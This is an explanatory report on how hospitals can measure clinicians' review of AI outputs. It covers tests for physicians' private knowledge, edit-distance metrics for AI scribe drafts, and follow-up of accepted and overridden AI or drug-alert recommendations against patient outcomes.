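The most accurate threshold was 7, with an accuracy of 0.79 compared with 0.55 for the physicians. But it would have sent home about 410 of the roughly 1,500 patients who had an adverse outcome, while the physicians sent home about 15. The comparison makes the score look better than it is because accuracy counts an unnecessary night in hospital and a missed haemorrhage as equally bad, whereas emergency physicians rightly treat the missed haemorrhage as worse. Still, the cautious threshold from the guidelines was also slightly more accurate than the physicians, and it would have hospitalised nearly as many of the patients who needed it.

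ExpertTest nevertheless found that the physicians knew something the score did not include. Every pair in this table has identical values for all nine items:

| Pairs | Swaps that add errors | Swaps that remove errors | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | under 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | under 0.001 |

A swap changes the number of errors only if the two patients had different decisions and different outcomes. The physicians hospitalised most patients, including both patients in most pairs, so only 44 of the 1,000 pairs met both conditions. In 42 of these, the physicians hospitalised the patient who went on to have an adverse outcome and sent the other home. In the remaining two, they did the reverse.

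Each of those swaps creates or removes one missed admission and one unnecessary admission together, so the result doesn't depend on how much worse one thinks it is to miss a bleed than to admit a patient unnecessarily.

The physicians may have known, for example, whether the patient took blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't include this information, and Alur and colleagues point out that it may also be missing from the patient's record.

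### The 100-pair case by hand

Only six of the 100 pairs affect the result. A swap adds errors in five of them and removes errors in the other. Six coin tosses have 2⁶ = 64 equally likely results.

The shuffled decisions beat the real ones only if the coin swaps the one helpful pair and leaves the five harmful pairs alone. That is one result in 64. They tie with the real ones if the coin swaps none of the six, which is one result, or if it swaps the helpful pair and exactly one of the five harmful pairs, which is five more. Chance therefore does better with probability 1/64 and ties with probability 6/64. Counting ties as half gives:

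*p* = (1 + 6/2) / 64 = 4/64 = 0.0625

The researchers estimated 0.061 from 1,000 random shuffles instead of listing all the possibilities. A stricter count, which treats every tie as favoring chance, gives 7/64, or about 0.11. Either way, 100 pairs are too few to rule out luck.

For 1,000 pairs, the same calculation gives a chance of about one in 18 billion that coin tosses would produce a split as lopsided as 42 to two. A hospital planning such a test should estimate how many of its pairs will differ in both decision and outcome, because the test uses only those pairs.

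### How the test can mislead

Poor matching can produce false alarms. If one patient in a pair is visibly sicker in the model's own data, a clinician can tell the two apart without private knowledge. When Alur and colleagues simulated 500 cases in which the clinician knew nothing extra and forced the test to pair all of them, the test wrongly detected private knowledge every time.

The bleeding study has a subtler version of this problem. The score groups measurements such as haemoglobin into bands, so physicians might have done better just by using the exact numbers. When the researchers matched patients on the exact numbers, no pair was identical, but the closest 1,000 pairs were very similar. Among those pairs, 36 swaps added errors and six removed them, so the exact numbers probably don't explain the result.

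A bigger worry is that ExpertTest assumes the clinician's decision doesn't affect what happens to the patient. Being in hospital may itself make an urgent procedure more likely. Hospitalising a patient would then help cause the outcome it was supposed to predict, and the physicians would look better informed than they were. The records also miss patients who were sent home and later went to a different hospital system with bleeding, which makes the decisions to discharge look better too.

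Alur and colleagues argue that the problem is small here because specialists, not emergency physicians, usually decided on procedures, and because the records show which discharged patients returned to the same system. These facts reduce the concern but don't remove it. The test is more reliable when the outcome is fixed before the clinician judges it, such as whether a nodule is malignant.

Pairing identical inputs is not practical for AI scribes and chatbots, because no two consultations have the same transcript. A hospital can instead pair cases in which the model gave the same recommendation. It can also train two predictors, one with the clinician's judgement as an input and one without, and compare how well they do on new cases.

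### How much is the information worth?

A tiny *p*-value can occur even when the clinician knows only a little that the model does not. Randomly swapping decisions within the 1,000 bleeding pairs would add an average of 40 errors among the 2,000 patients. By this measure, the physicians' extra knowledge raised their accuracy by about two percentage points.

In a 2024 paper, Alur and colleagues offer a more general way to measure what physicians add. Matching on all nine items split 2,893 of the bleeding patients into 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. Alur and colleagues instead sorted patients into larger groups within which no model of a chosen type could predict the outcome much better than by guessing the same value for everyone. They call the patients in such a group *indistinguishable* to those models. If the physician's decisions still correlate with the outcome within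 a group, the physician is adding information that those models do not capture.

The size of the contribution depends on the covariance between decision and outcome. Compared with any model of the chosen type, using the physician's decision lowers the average squared error in the group by at least:

4 · Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)²

less a small allowance for imperfect grouping. The 4 comes from ordinary regression, where a predictor reduces squared error by its squared covariance with the outcome divided by its own variance. The variance of a judgement between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4.

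Suppose a group has 100 patients, of whom 50 will have an adverse outcome, and no model can predict which 50. A physician hospitalises 50 patients, including 30 of those who will have the outcome. The covariance is 0.30 − 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.05, so the gain is 4 × 0.05² = 0.01. We can check this by comparing forecasts. Without the physician, the best forecast is 50% for everyone, with a squared error of 0.25. With the physician, it is 60% for those in hospital and 40% for the rest, with a squared error of 0.24.

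For the bleeding patients, the researchers chose simple decision trees as the type of model and got seven groups. Physicians' decisions still carried information within some groups. Across all 724 test patients, adding the decisions lowered the squared error from 0.1442 to 0.1362, but the two confidence intervals overlapped heavily. A paired comparison might have been more sensitive.

Grouping patients also suggests where a physician's time is most useful. One policy in the paper uses the physician's decision in only one of the seven groups and automates the other 86% of decisions. It would hospitalise 53.6% of the patients who didn't need it, against 77.0% for the physicians, but it would catch 97.4% of adverse outcomes instead of 99.7%. Guidelines recommend at least 99%, so Alur and colleagues caution against using this policy on real patients. They also evaluated 2,187 policies on the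 same 724 patients, so the results of the best-looking one will be partly due to chance.

### Two studies of chest X-rays

Radiology also has *indistinguishable* cases. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) compares three radiologists with eight algorithms on 500 chest X-rays, using the majority view of five other radiologists as the reference standard. The radiologists were no better on average than the algorithms at detecting a collapsed area of lung. But in 148 cases (29.6%), all eight algorithms gave the same positive answer, and the radiologists could partly tell which of those answers were wrong.

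The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 positives were right and 42 were wrong. If each radiologist had reviewed these answers and had the final say, the results would have been:

| | Errors removed | Correct answers made wrong | Net errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | −9 |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

All three removed a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, so their judgements contained information about which answers were wrong. But giving them the final say would have barely reduced errors in two cases and increased them in the third. Their doubts are probably a better reason to get a second opinion than to change the answer.

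A second approach puts a value on the clinician's information directly. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, define it as:

value added = best score using the AI's output and the clinician's judgement − best score using the AI's output alone

"Best" means the score of an ideal decision-maker who knows how reliable each source is and combines them perfectly, so it sets an upper limit on what the clinician's judgement could contribute. To estimate it, a hospital trains one predictor on the AI's output alone and another on the AI's output and the clinician's judgement, then scores the decisions each would lead to.

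Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, tested this using chest X-rays and radiologists' reports from a Boston hospital. They treated five AI models and the radiologists' reports as evidence of heart trouble and used blood tests as the reference standard. The reports added information to all five models. Each model also added information to the reports, equal to at least 20% of all the information the reports and models could provide together.

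The blood tests make this a better reference standard than other radiologists' opinions, but software reduced each report to positive, negative or uncertain, which probably lost some of what the radiologists knew. The result also depends on the choice of predictor. In a check on the same task, three standard methods gave values of 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108 for the information in the images, so a hospital should try more than one.

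A clinician's agreement can be valuable too. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A clinician and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If either one flags a patient, the chance of disease is only 6.5%. If both flag the patient using separate evidence, the chance rises to 83.1%. But if the clinician is only repeating the AI's evidence, the chance stays at 6.5%.

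### Getting a judgement that the AI has not influenced

All these methods depend on knowing what the clinician thought before seeing the AI's answer. Otherwise, a clinician who noticed something at the bedside but then deferred to the AI will seem to have had no information beyond the AI's. The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose a hospital matches patients on nine recorded items, but its AI also uses the transcript of the visit. If clinicians copy the AI, the hospital will wrongly credit them with information the AI got from the transcript.

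The remedy is to have clinicians record a brief first judgement for a random sample of cases, and lock it before they see the AI draft. For a visit note, they might list the diagnosis, allergies and medication changes. This takes extra time, so it suits a study better than daily practice.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) describes a more elaborate design, from the chest X-ray dataset Collab-CXR. Clinicians read cases with the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions added, with the medical history added, or with both. The AI had only the X-ray. Comparing the two conditions without AI shows how much the history helps clinicians, and comparing the two with AI shows whether they still use it when they have the AI's predictions.

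Even a locked first judgement doesn't fully separate the clinician from the model, because clinicians' suspicions often reach the model through the tests they order. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites an early version of a sepsis model from Epic, the health-records company. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance, the model scored 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47 on those also made before clinicians had begun planning treatment.

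The two scores cover different sets of predictions, so the drop doesn't measure exactly how much the model depended on clinicians. But if a model's inputs include a test that a worried doctor ordered, ExpertTest may show that the doctor adds nothing, even though the model would do worse without the doctor. The score of an updated version of the sepsis model fell by only about 0.02 in a similar check, so a hospital needs to examine the model it uses.

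### When the model improves

A model may later gain information that only clinicians have now. If the physicians' advantage in the bleeding study came from asking about blood thinners, the hospital could add the answer to that question to the model's inputs. Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap between human and AI information stays roughly constant while an AI gets better at using the same sources, but can change when the AI gains new sources, such as a camera or a sensor.

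The radiologists in the eight-algorithm study had a less secure advantage. Like the algorithms, they saw only the X-rays, so they were extracting more information from the same images. An improved image model might learn to do the same. A result for one model therefore needs to be rechecked when the supplier changes the model or connects it to new data.

### Does the information reach the signed version?

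People can fail to use what they know, and they can ignore information an AI gives them. Guo and colleagues also analysed an experiment in which 5,524 people recruited online judged whether videos were fake, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information, and the people's first answers contained about 15%. Their revised answers contained about 30%, so they would have preserved more information by copying the AI. The participants weren't clinicians, but a clinician who knows that a patient takes a blood thinner can also sign a draft that omits it.

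A hospital can look for this loss by applying the value-added formula to the signed version instead of the AI's output. If a clinician's first judgement adds information to the draft but none to the signed version, the clinician's knowledge was used in the review. If it still adds information to the signed version, the clinician knew something useful that was left out. The hospital could then try asking clinicians for it directly, for example with a required question about blood thinners beside the draft.

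## Edit-distance metrics: what changes to a draft reveal

Clinicians can add what they notice or know to the record only by changing the draft. A hospital that stores both the draft and the final version can automatically measure how much text they changed in every output. The amount changed doesn't show how well they reviewed the draft, because a large change can leave every fact intact and a tiny one can reverse a diagnosis.

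### How the metrics work

The *Levenshtein distance* between two texts is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. *Clinical Term Normalization Using Learned Edit Patterns and Subconcept Matching* gives the example of turning "glycemic" into "glycemias", which takes two edits, inserting an "a" and substituting "s" for "c". The distance can also be counted in whole words. Long notes leave room for more edits than short ones, so researchers usually divide the distance by the length of the longer version to get a *normalised* distance.

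The *share of words retained* is one minus the number of word edits divided by the length of the final version. *ROUGE-1* counts the words that two texts share. With the draft as the reference text, it gives the share of the draft's words that remain in the final version.

Suppose an AI scribe writes "Patient denies chest pain and takes metoprolol 50 mg daily". The clinician changes this to "Patient reports chest pain and takes metoprolol 50 mg twice daily".

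| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein distance in words | 1 substitution + 1 insertion | 2 |
| Normalised distance in words | 2 edits / 11 words | 18% |
| Normalised distance in characters | 11 edits / 65 characters | 17% |
| Share of words retained | 1 − 2/11 | 82% |
| ROUGE-1 | 9 of the draft's 10 words survive | 90% |

None of these numbers reflects that the note now says the patient has chest pain and takes twice as much of the drug. In a full note, such edits are a tiny share of the words. Changing "denies" to "reports" in a 300-word note alters 0.3% of the words but reverses a finding, while restyling 60 words alters 20% of the note without changing any facts.

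The formulas can also give conflicting results. If a clinician cuts a 300-word draft to 100 words, the normalised distance is 67%, but the share of words retained is minus 100%, because the 200 deletions are twice the length of what remains. Moving a ten-word sentence to another section can add 20 edits to the Levenshtein distance but leaves ROUGE-1 unchanged, because ROUGE-1 ignores word order. The ROUGE-1 score would also be perfect if a clinician changed "allergic to penicillin but not aspirin" to "allergic to aspirin but not penicillin". A hospital comparing its edit rate with a published one has to check that both use the same formula.

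### What deployments have recorded

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months. The supplier calculated the share of words retained, but the hospital got the figure for only 960 individual notes because of technical problems. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in these notes and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Physicians' average edit rates ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, so how much a note is edited depends heavily on the physician.

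In the Dutch study of drafted replies, clinicians started from the draft for 58% of messages. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suspected that some of them had opened the draft by accident and then deleted it, so they set a minimum overlap of 10% on BLEU-1. This metric is similar to ROUGE-1 and measures how much of one text's wording appears in the other. Only 43% of the replies that started from a draft, or about a quarter of all replies, reached the minimum.

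That 43% may be too low. Replies below the minimum had a median BLEU-1 of 0.01 but a median ROUGE-1 of 0.58. Both scores count shared single words, and the drafts and replies were of broadly similar length, so a gap this large is hard to explain. Even replies that clinicians wrote from scratch had a ROUGE-1 of 0.16, presumably because any two messages to the same patient share some words.

In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, clinicians edited 248 AI-drafted notes, adding a median of 50 words per note and deleting a median of zero. An invented finding stays in a note unless someone deletes, replaces or contradicts it. The clinicians therefore probably removed no invented content from at least half of these notes, either because there was none or because they missed it.

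Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, measured both the amount of editing and the quality of the result. They took 100 past admissions to NYU Langone, a New York health system, and had a tool built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarize each hospital stay, which a physician had already summarized. Resident physicians read each patient's chart for ten minutes, then had three minutes to improve a summary without knowing whether a physician or the tool had written it. This was a simulation, and none of the edited summaries went to a patient's next doctor.

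The residents edited the AI drafts less than the physicians' summaries, with an average normalised edit distance of 31.5% against 44.8%. Attending physicians then compared the edited versions in pairs, also without knowing their origin. In 200 comparisons, they judged that the physician-written version had less false content in 52, that the AI-drafted version did in 19, and that there was no difference in 129. So the AI summaries were edited less but still ended up with somewhat more errors, though most of the differences were slight and the attendings also found the AI versions more complete.

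Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors. They may be right, but nobody compared the summaries for errors before the residents edited them. The residents may have missed more errors in the AI drafts, or those drafts may have had more errors to begin with.

The study also tried to measure how much editing changed each summary's meaning. A language model trained on clinical notes converted each summary into a list of numbers before and after editing, and the researchers calculated how much the numbers changed. By this measure, the AI drafts changed by 2.4% and the physicians' summaries by 4.9%. The measure compares whole documents, so one reversed finding in a long summary would probably barely affect it. Small and colleagues say researchers still need to establish how much change is clinically significant.

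### Why the edit rate does not give the catch rate

A clinician who changes 1% of a draft may have read a good draft carefully or signed a bad one after a glance. To tell these cases apart, a hospital has to know whether the draft contained errors.

A high edit rate is also hard to interpret, because clinicians often disagree about what is worth saying or how to say it. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) asked three clinicians to answer the same 40 patient messages. They calculated how much editing one clinician would save by starting from another's reply to reach the one they would have written themselves. The saving was only 24%, compared with 26% for drafts from the best AI model they tested.

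These are predicted edits, and a real clinician might well send a colleague's sensible reply unchanged. But the result suggests that a clinician could rewrite most of an error-free draft. Some of the disagreement was about substance. Several clinicians thought that telling patients what to do if they got worse burdened them more than it helped, while others included such advice.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a draft from the same study that needed changing. A 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug complained of constant nausea. The AI suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, but the physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant. An edit-distance metric would give this question no more weight than a friendlier greeting of the same length. In the same article, Tim Burdick, a physician who worked on the study, guesses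 that a draft brings a substantial benefit only if clinicians edit less than 30% of it. His guess is about effort, so a hospital shouldn't use it as a safety threshold.

Clinicians also edit visit notes for reasons that have little to do with errors. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*. Seventeen talked about protecting the accuracy of the record, 25 about billing, legal or evidentiary requirements, and 26 about making the note more professional or quicker to read. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the diagnosis turned out differently. The share of edits that each reason explains could be quite different from the share of clinicians who mentioned it.

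In the Davis pilot, ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words in their notes, about four times as much as the family physicians. Yet they reported no errors in the 26 drafts they rated. They were evidently changing a lot of text that they didn't consider wrong, although the edit figures cover only 21 notes and the physicians were grading their own drafts.

An example with two hypothetical clinics shows how little can be inferred about the catch rate from the edit rate. Each clinic reviews 100 drafts of 300 words. At each clinic, 20 drafts contain an error, and each correction changes five words.

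| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Words changed | 2,700 of 30,000 | 2,700 of 30,000 |
| Edit rate | 9% | 9% |
| Words changed to correct errors | 90 | 10 |
| Words changed for style | 2,610 | 2,690 |
| Errors removed | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 10% |

Even in Clinic A, corrections make up only about 3% of the changed words. If its clinicians stopped correcting errors but still edited for style as much as before, the edit rate would fall from 9% to 8.7%, a drop too small to notice on a dashboard.

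### Classifying edits by what they change

A more useful count separates changes to clinical facts from changes to wording. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* for 200 encounters at Irvine, covering 73 clinicians and 33 specialties. They included only notes that clinicians had edited, so the study can't show how often clinicians edit AI drafts.

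The researchers ran software that compares two texts word by word. It found 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements. A single changed word often makes no sense alone, so they grouped the changes into 713 *edit units*, each the smallest run of sentences that contained the whole change. Two researchers read some of the units and drafted a list of codes, and a team of eight tested and revised it until they had settled their recurring disagreements. The final list had 11 codes, and one unit could have several.

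| Code | Example of an edit | Share of edit units |
|---|---|---|
| Test, procedure or order | "EEG not done" → deleted | 40.0% |
| Symptom | "cramping" → "cramping at night" | 30.3% |
| Medication | "Keppra one pump BID" → "Keppra 500 mg BID" | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | "epilepsy" → "refractory focal epilepsy" | 25.9% |
| Lay or technical wording | "pain" → "myalgia" | 7.2% |
| Abbreviation | "right arm" → "R arm" | 4.5% |
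| Certainty | "due to" → "likely due to" | 4.1% |
| Empathy or politeness | nothing → "It was a pleasure to see Ms. …" | 3.1% |

The other three codes cover medical history, social circumstances, and names or other personal details. Agreement between coders was moderate (average kappa 0.568), so small differences between codes mean little.

By this count, most edits touched clinical content. The codes record the subject of an edit and don't show whether the draft was wrong, so the count is weaker evidence than it seems against the argument that clinicians mainly edit for style. For example, "cramping at night" is more informative than "cramping", but both may be true. The codes also don't cover shortening or reorganising a note, which Guo and colleagues describe as frequent. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and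 colleagues, 2026) found that, in a larger set of notes from Irvine, clinicians cut everyday and technical medical terms by almost the same proportion, 28% and 29%, which looks more like shortening than correction.

Some of the most important edits are very short, such as changing "denies" to "reports". *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) studies how clinicians alter expressions of doubt in 62,811 pairs of draft and final sections. Across all the sections, whether or not they expressed doubt, clinicians replaced an average of about four words per section and inserted an average of 40. An edit-distance score therefore mostly reflects additions (and deletions) rather than replacements.

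Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, also ask whether the model had the information it needed to get the text right. They call an edit *grounded* if the model's inputs support it and *ungrounded* otherwise. For example, adding a dose that the patient mentioned during the visit is a grounded edit, while adding a laboratory result that arrived later is ungrounded. Using data from 30,000 encounters with a commercial scribe, they estimate that more than 45% of the notes that clinicians edited contained at least one ungrounded edit.

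Separating grounded from ungrounded edits helps a study of sign-off identify where the value of a review might come from. Grounded corrections fix mistakes that a better model could avoid. Ungrounded edits may contain knowledge that only the clinician has, or they may be the clinician's own errors. The transcript isn't enough to tell which, so someone has to check these edits against the chart, later results or the clinician's explanation.

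An AI model can sort some of the edits. Jeong and colleagues tested one on simulated edits to discharge summaries. The model agreed with nurse practitioners in 18 of 24 cases on whether an edit was clinical, but in only 13 of 25 on whether an edit was personal preference. The nurse practitioners were unanimous on just 16 of those 25. A hospital could use a model to set aside obvious formatting changes and have clinicians classify the rest.

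### Did the edits make the note more accurate?

Guo and colleagues didn't have the recordings and didn't check whether either version was correct. A hospital that repeats their analysis can add that check by having raters judge the passage before and after each edit. It can then classify each edit by whether it removes an error, introduces one, replaces one error with another, or doesn't affect accuracy.

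Classifying the edits still can't give a catch rate, because an error the clinician missed leaves no edit to classify. To calculate one, the hospital needs a list of errors that raters found or an auditor planted. Each error on the list counts once, however many words the correction took.

Counting errors by type can reveal gaps in review that a total would hide. Zhou and colleagues recorded errors in 75 dictated discharge summaries before and after physicians signed them. Medication errors fell from 14 to six, but diagnosis errors stayed at nine and physical-examination errors at 14. The total fell by 32 errors, 19 of them in ordinary English with no clinical content. These are net figures, so a list of individual errors would be needed to show whether physicians corrected some errors and introduced others.

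Even if few edits introduce errors, those errors can offset much of the benefit of review. The Irvine notes had about 3.6 edit units each. If 1% of such edits introduced an error, review would add between three and four errors per hundred notes, and a hospital whose reviewers removed only five per hundred would gain very little. To estimate the share of edits that introduce errors, raters can check a random sample against the source. They should sample clinical edits at a higher rate than formatting changes, then weight the results to match the full set.

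### Review time and reading time

Logs of how long a clinician had the draft open can show that a review was too short to be thorough. The emergency-department study estimates that reading all 44,589 words of its AI notes would take 3.1 hours, which is 240 words a minute or 45 seconds per note. At that speed, a 300-word note takes 75 seconds to read, so a clinician who signs it 15 seconds after opening it has had time to read about 60 words.

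The log has to record how long the draft was on screen, because the wait for a signature can run to months, as it did in Zhou's study. Even screen time includes phone calls and conversations. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues therefore excluded messages on which a clinician spent more than ten minutes before starting a reply or more than six minutes writing it, about 4% in each case. Excluding long times is sensible for estimating workload, but a study of careless review should keep all the short ones.

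The remaining times are consistent with clinicians reading the drafts they used. Those who kept a good part of the draft took a median of 53 seconds before starting to reply, compared with 34 seconds for those who chose a blank page. A typical 53-word draft takes about 13 of those 19 extra seconds to read, which left little time to check the chart, though clinicians may have done so while editing.

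Review time can't replace a catch rate, because a long review isn't necessarily a careful one and an experienced clinician may safely skim a routine note. Time is more informative when combined with draft length and edits. A clinician who signs long drafts within seconds and without edits has almost certainly not reviewed them, though any one of those facts alone might have an innocent explanation. In an audit with planted errors, the hospital can also test whether its clinicians miss more errors when they review quickly.

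### What edit distance is good for

Edit distance can identify clinicians who never change anything. Cho and colleagues sorted 207 Irvine clinicians by how much they altered the medical vocabulary of their drafts. Four made no such changes in any section, while 28 edited so heavily that they seem to have been rewriting their notes. The other 175 left about one section in 18 unchanged. A clinician who edits at that rate would almost never leave 20 sections in a row untouched, so a run that long is worth investigating. The next step is to score some of that clinician's signed notes against the source. If the drafts were good, telling the clinician to edit more would only produce cosmetic changes.

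Edit distance can also show that something has changed after a model update. The hospital should compare each clinician's edit rate with that clinician's earlier rate, because the overall average moves whenever the mix of clinicians does. Suppose two physicians sign equal numbers of notes of the same length, and one changes 2% of the words while the other changes 60%. The average is 31%. If the second physician's share drops to a quarter of all the notes, the average falls to 16.5%, although neither physician has changed how they edit.

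If edit distance shifts suddenly across many clinicians on the day of an update, the cause is probably the model. A slow decline is harder to explain. The drafts may be improving, clinicians may be learning to speak in ways the scribe handles well, or clinicians may be paying less attention. The Davis researchers recommend tracking both unedited and heavily edited notes for early signs that physicians are becoming less vigilant.

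A fall in the edit rate after an update doesn't prove that the new model is more accurate, especially if the supplier trained it on clinicians' edits. Jeong and colleagues trained three small models on simulated edits, including some that the patients' records did not support. The models' summaries then matched clinicians' writing more closely but contained more unsupported statements. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5. Removing the unsupported edits before training largely prevented this. Clinicians might well change less in a draft that looks like their own writing, even where the model made things up. When the edit rate changes after an update, the hospital should score a sample of old and new drafts against the same reference standard before deciding whether the model has improved.

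## Following overrides and acceptances to patient outcomes

Comparing drafts with final versions shows whether clinicians made the record more accurate. When an AI system recommends an action, such as a drug, a test or a discharge, the hospital also wants to know whether patients did better because a clinician accepted or overrode it. To find out, the hospital has to link each decision to what happened to the patient, which mostly takes good records. It then has to work out what would have happened under the other decision, which is much harder.

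### What an override rate leaves out

Much of the evidence on overrides comes from drug alerts, which ordering software shows when, for example, a doctor prescribes a high dose or two drugs that interact. These alerts generally follow fixed rules and check the doctor's order, whereas in sign-off the doctor checks the AI's output. In both cases, the doctor has to decide whether to follow a machine's advice.

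*Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018) examined high-dose alerts in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Prescribers overrode 93% of the alerts, and reviewers judged 88.8% of the overrides appropriate. The largest group, 262 alerts, concerned insulin infusions, and the reviewers judged all of those overrides appropriate. The software used a general list of maximum doses that nobody had adapted to intensive care.

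Reviewers in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* were less forgiving of overridden drug-interaction alerts in primary care, judging 158 of 496 overrides (32%) inappropriate. The override rate doesn't show how many overrides were inappropriate, so someone has to review the cases.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many physicians withdrew an order after an alert and later placed it again, so it counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override. A hospital that logs only the first response to an alert would count those cases as acceptances.

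### Linking each decision to its outcome

A hospital can link decisions to outcomes in five steps:

1. Log every recommendation, what the clinician did with it, and when.
2. Check what the patient actually received.
3. Choose, in advance, an outcome that the decision could plausibly affect and a period in which to look for it.
4. Search for that outcome in the same way after acceptances and overrides, including by phoning patients who may have gone elsewhere.
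5. Ask clinicians who don't know whether their colleague accepted the recommendation to judge whether the decision contributed to the outcome.

Wong and colleagues followed each patient from the override until the drug order stopped. They looked only for harm that matched the alert, such as a slow heartbeat after a warning about digoxin. One person summarised the chart, and two others, who did not know whether the override had been appropriate, decided whether the drug had caused harm.

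The drug reached the patient after 791 of the 1,259 appropriate overrides (63%), but after only 20 of the 159 inappropriate ones (13%). Pharmacists, nurses or other prescribers may have stopped the drug in many of the other 139 cases. A hospital that looks only at the patient's outcome, and not at whether the drug was given, may credit the overriding clinician with preventing harm when someone else stopped the drug.

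Clinicians' stated reasons are of limited use. Prescribers gave a reason for only 23% of the overrides, and more than half of those reasons were "Will monitor". In those cases, a hospital can check whether the monitoring took place.

### Overridden alerts and adverse drug events

Wong and colleagues found 11 adverse drug events, which are injuries from the use of a drug. They reported 5.0 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones, counting only overrides after which the patient received the drug. The last column below is based on all overrides.

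| Override | Number | Drug given | Adverse events | Per 100 drugs given | Per 100 overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 1,259 | 791 | 10 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Inappropriate | 159 | 20 | 1 | 5.0 | 0.6 |

The fourfold difference depends on one patient with a kidney injury who received too much of the antibiotic cefepime and had a change in mental state. The paper reports a *p*-value below 0.001, but the test it names, Fisher's exact test, gives about 0.24 for these counts. Inappropriate overrides did no more harm per override than appropriate ones, presumably because so few of the drugs were given.

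Other studies give stronger evidence that inappropriate overrides harm patients. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, found five studies that compared harm after appropriate and inappropriate overrides, and all five reported more harm after the inappropriate ones. One of them, also by Wong's team, covered five types of alert and found 16.5 possible or definite adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The gap was widest for alerts about kidney function (30.8 compared with 0) and much smaller for alerts about dose (17.6 compared with 11.1).

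Small numbers limit some of this research. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises a study of more than 47,000 overridden alerts that identified only seven adverse drug events. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) found no such events after 43 overrides of alerts about drugs that patients should not take together. With so few cases, the true rate could still be about 8%.

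These studies suggest that expert reviewers can identify the more dangerous overrides. But the studies compare overrides only with other overrides, so they don't show whether overriding is better or worse for patients than accepting.

### Errors in accepted recommendations

In the opening example of 100 outputs, the reviewer missed eight errors, all in the 84 drafts they accepted. A hospital that followed only the overrides would find 12 good changes and four bad ones, which looks like a decent review, but it would not find the eight missed errors.

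*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examines both overrides and acceptances in 16 primary care clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya. Clinical officers, who are licensed to diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians, wrote their notes and could then press a button for advice from GPT-4o. They did so in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024. Kenyan physicians compared the notes before and after the advice in a random sample of 1,469 of these consultations.

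The physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%). They considered 37 of these a major safety concern and 78 a minor one. Clinical officers adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, and did not act on it in 48. So 67 of the 115 (58%) reached the final documentation at least in part. In one case, the advice led to an inappropriate antibiotic prescription.

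Penda's clinical quality team then checked follow-up records and incident reports and found no harm to patients from the advice. This is only partly reassuring, because the true rate of harm could still be about 5% even if none of 67 patients was harmed, and the clinic may never hear about a patient who goes to a hospital elsewhere.

The physicians' gradings are also uncertain. Most records had only one reviewer, and one reviewer raised ten of the 37 major concerns. When the researchers looked at the major cases again, they thought many were judgement calls. In most, the AI had left something out or endorsed a mistake in the clinical officer's first notes, rather than proposing a new harmful action.

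In the study, clinical officers followed 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. Officers leaving their plans unchanged could explain much of this gap, without any preference for bad advice. An officer can "follow" advice that endorses an existing mistake by changing nothing, whereas following beneficial advice usually means rewriting the plan.

The records also allow a rough estimate of what human control of the plan added. If all the advice had taken effect automatically, another 48 harmful recommendations would have reached the plan. But in 362 records, the clinical officer kept a risky plan after the AI had offered helpful guidance. By this count, the clinical officers blocked far more good advice than bad. The count doesn't reflect how serious each case was, and the AI relied on notes the clinical officers had written, so the count is not a fair measure of AI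 alone.

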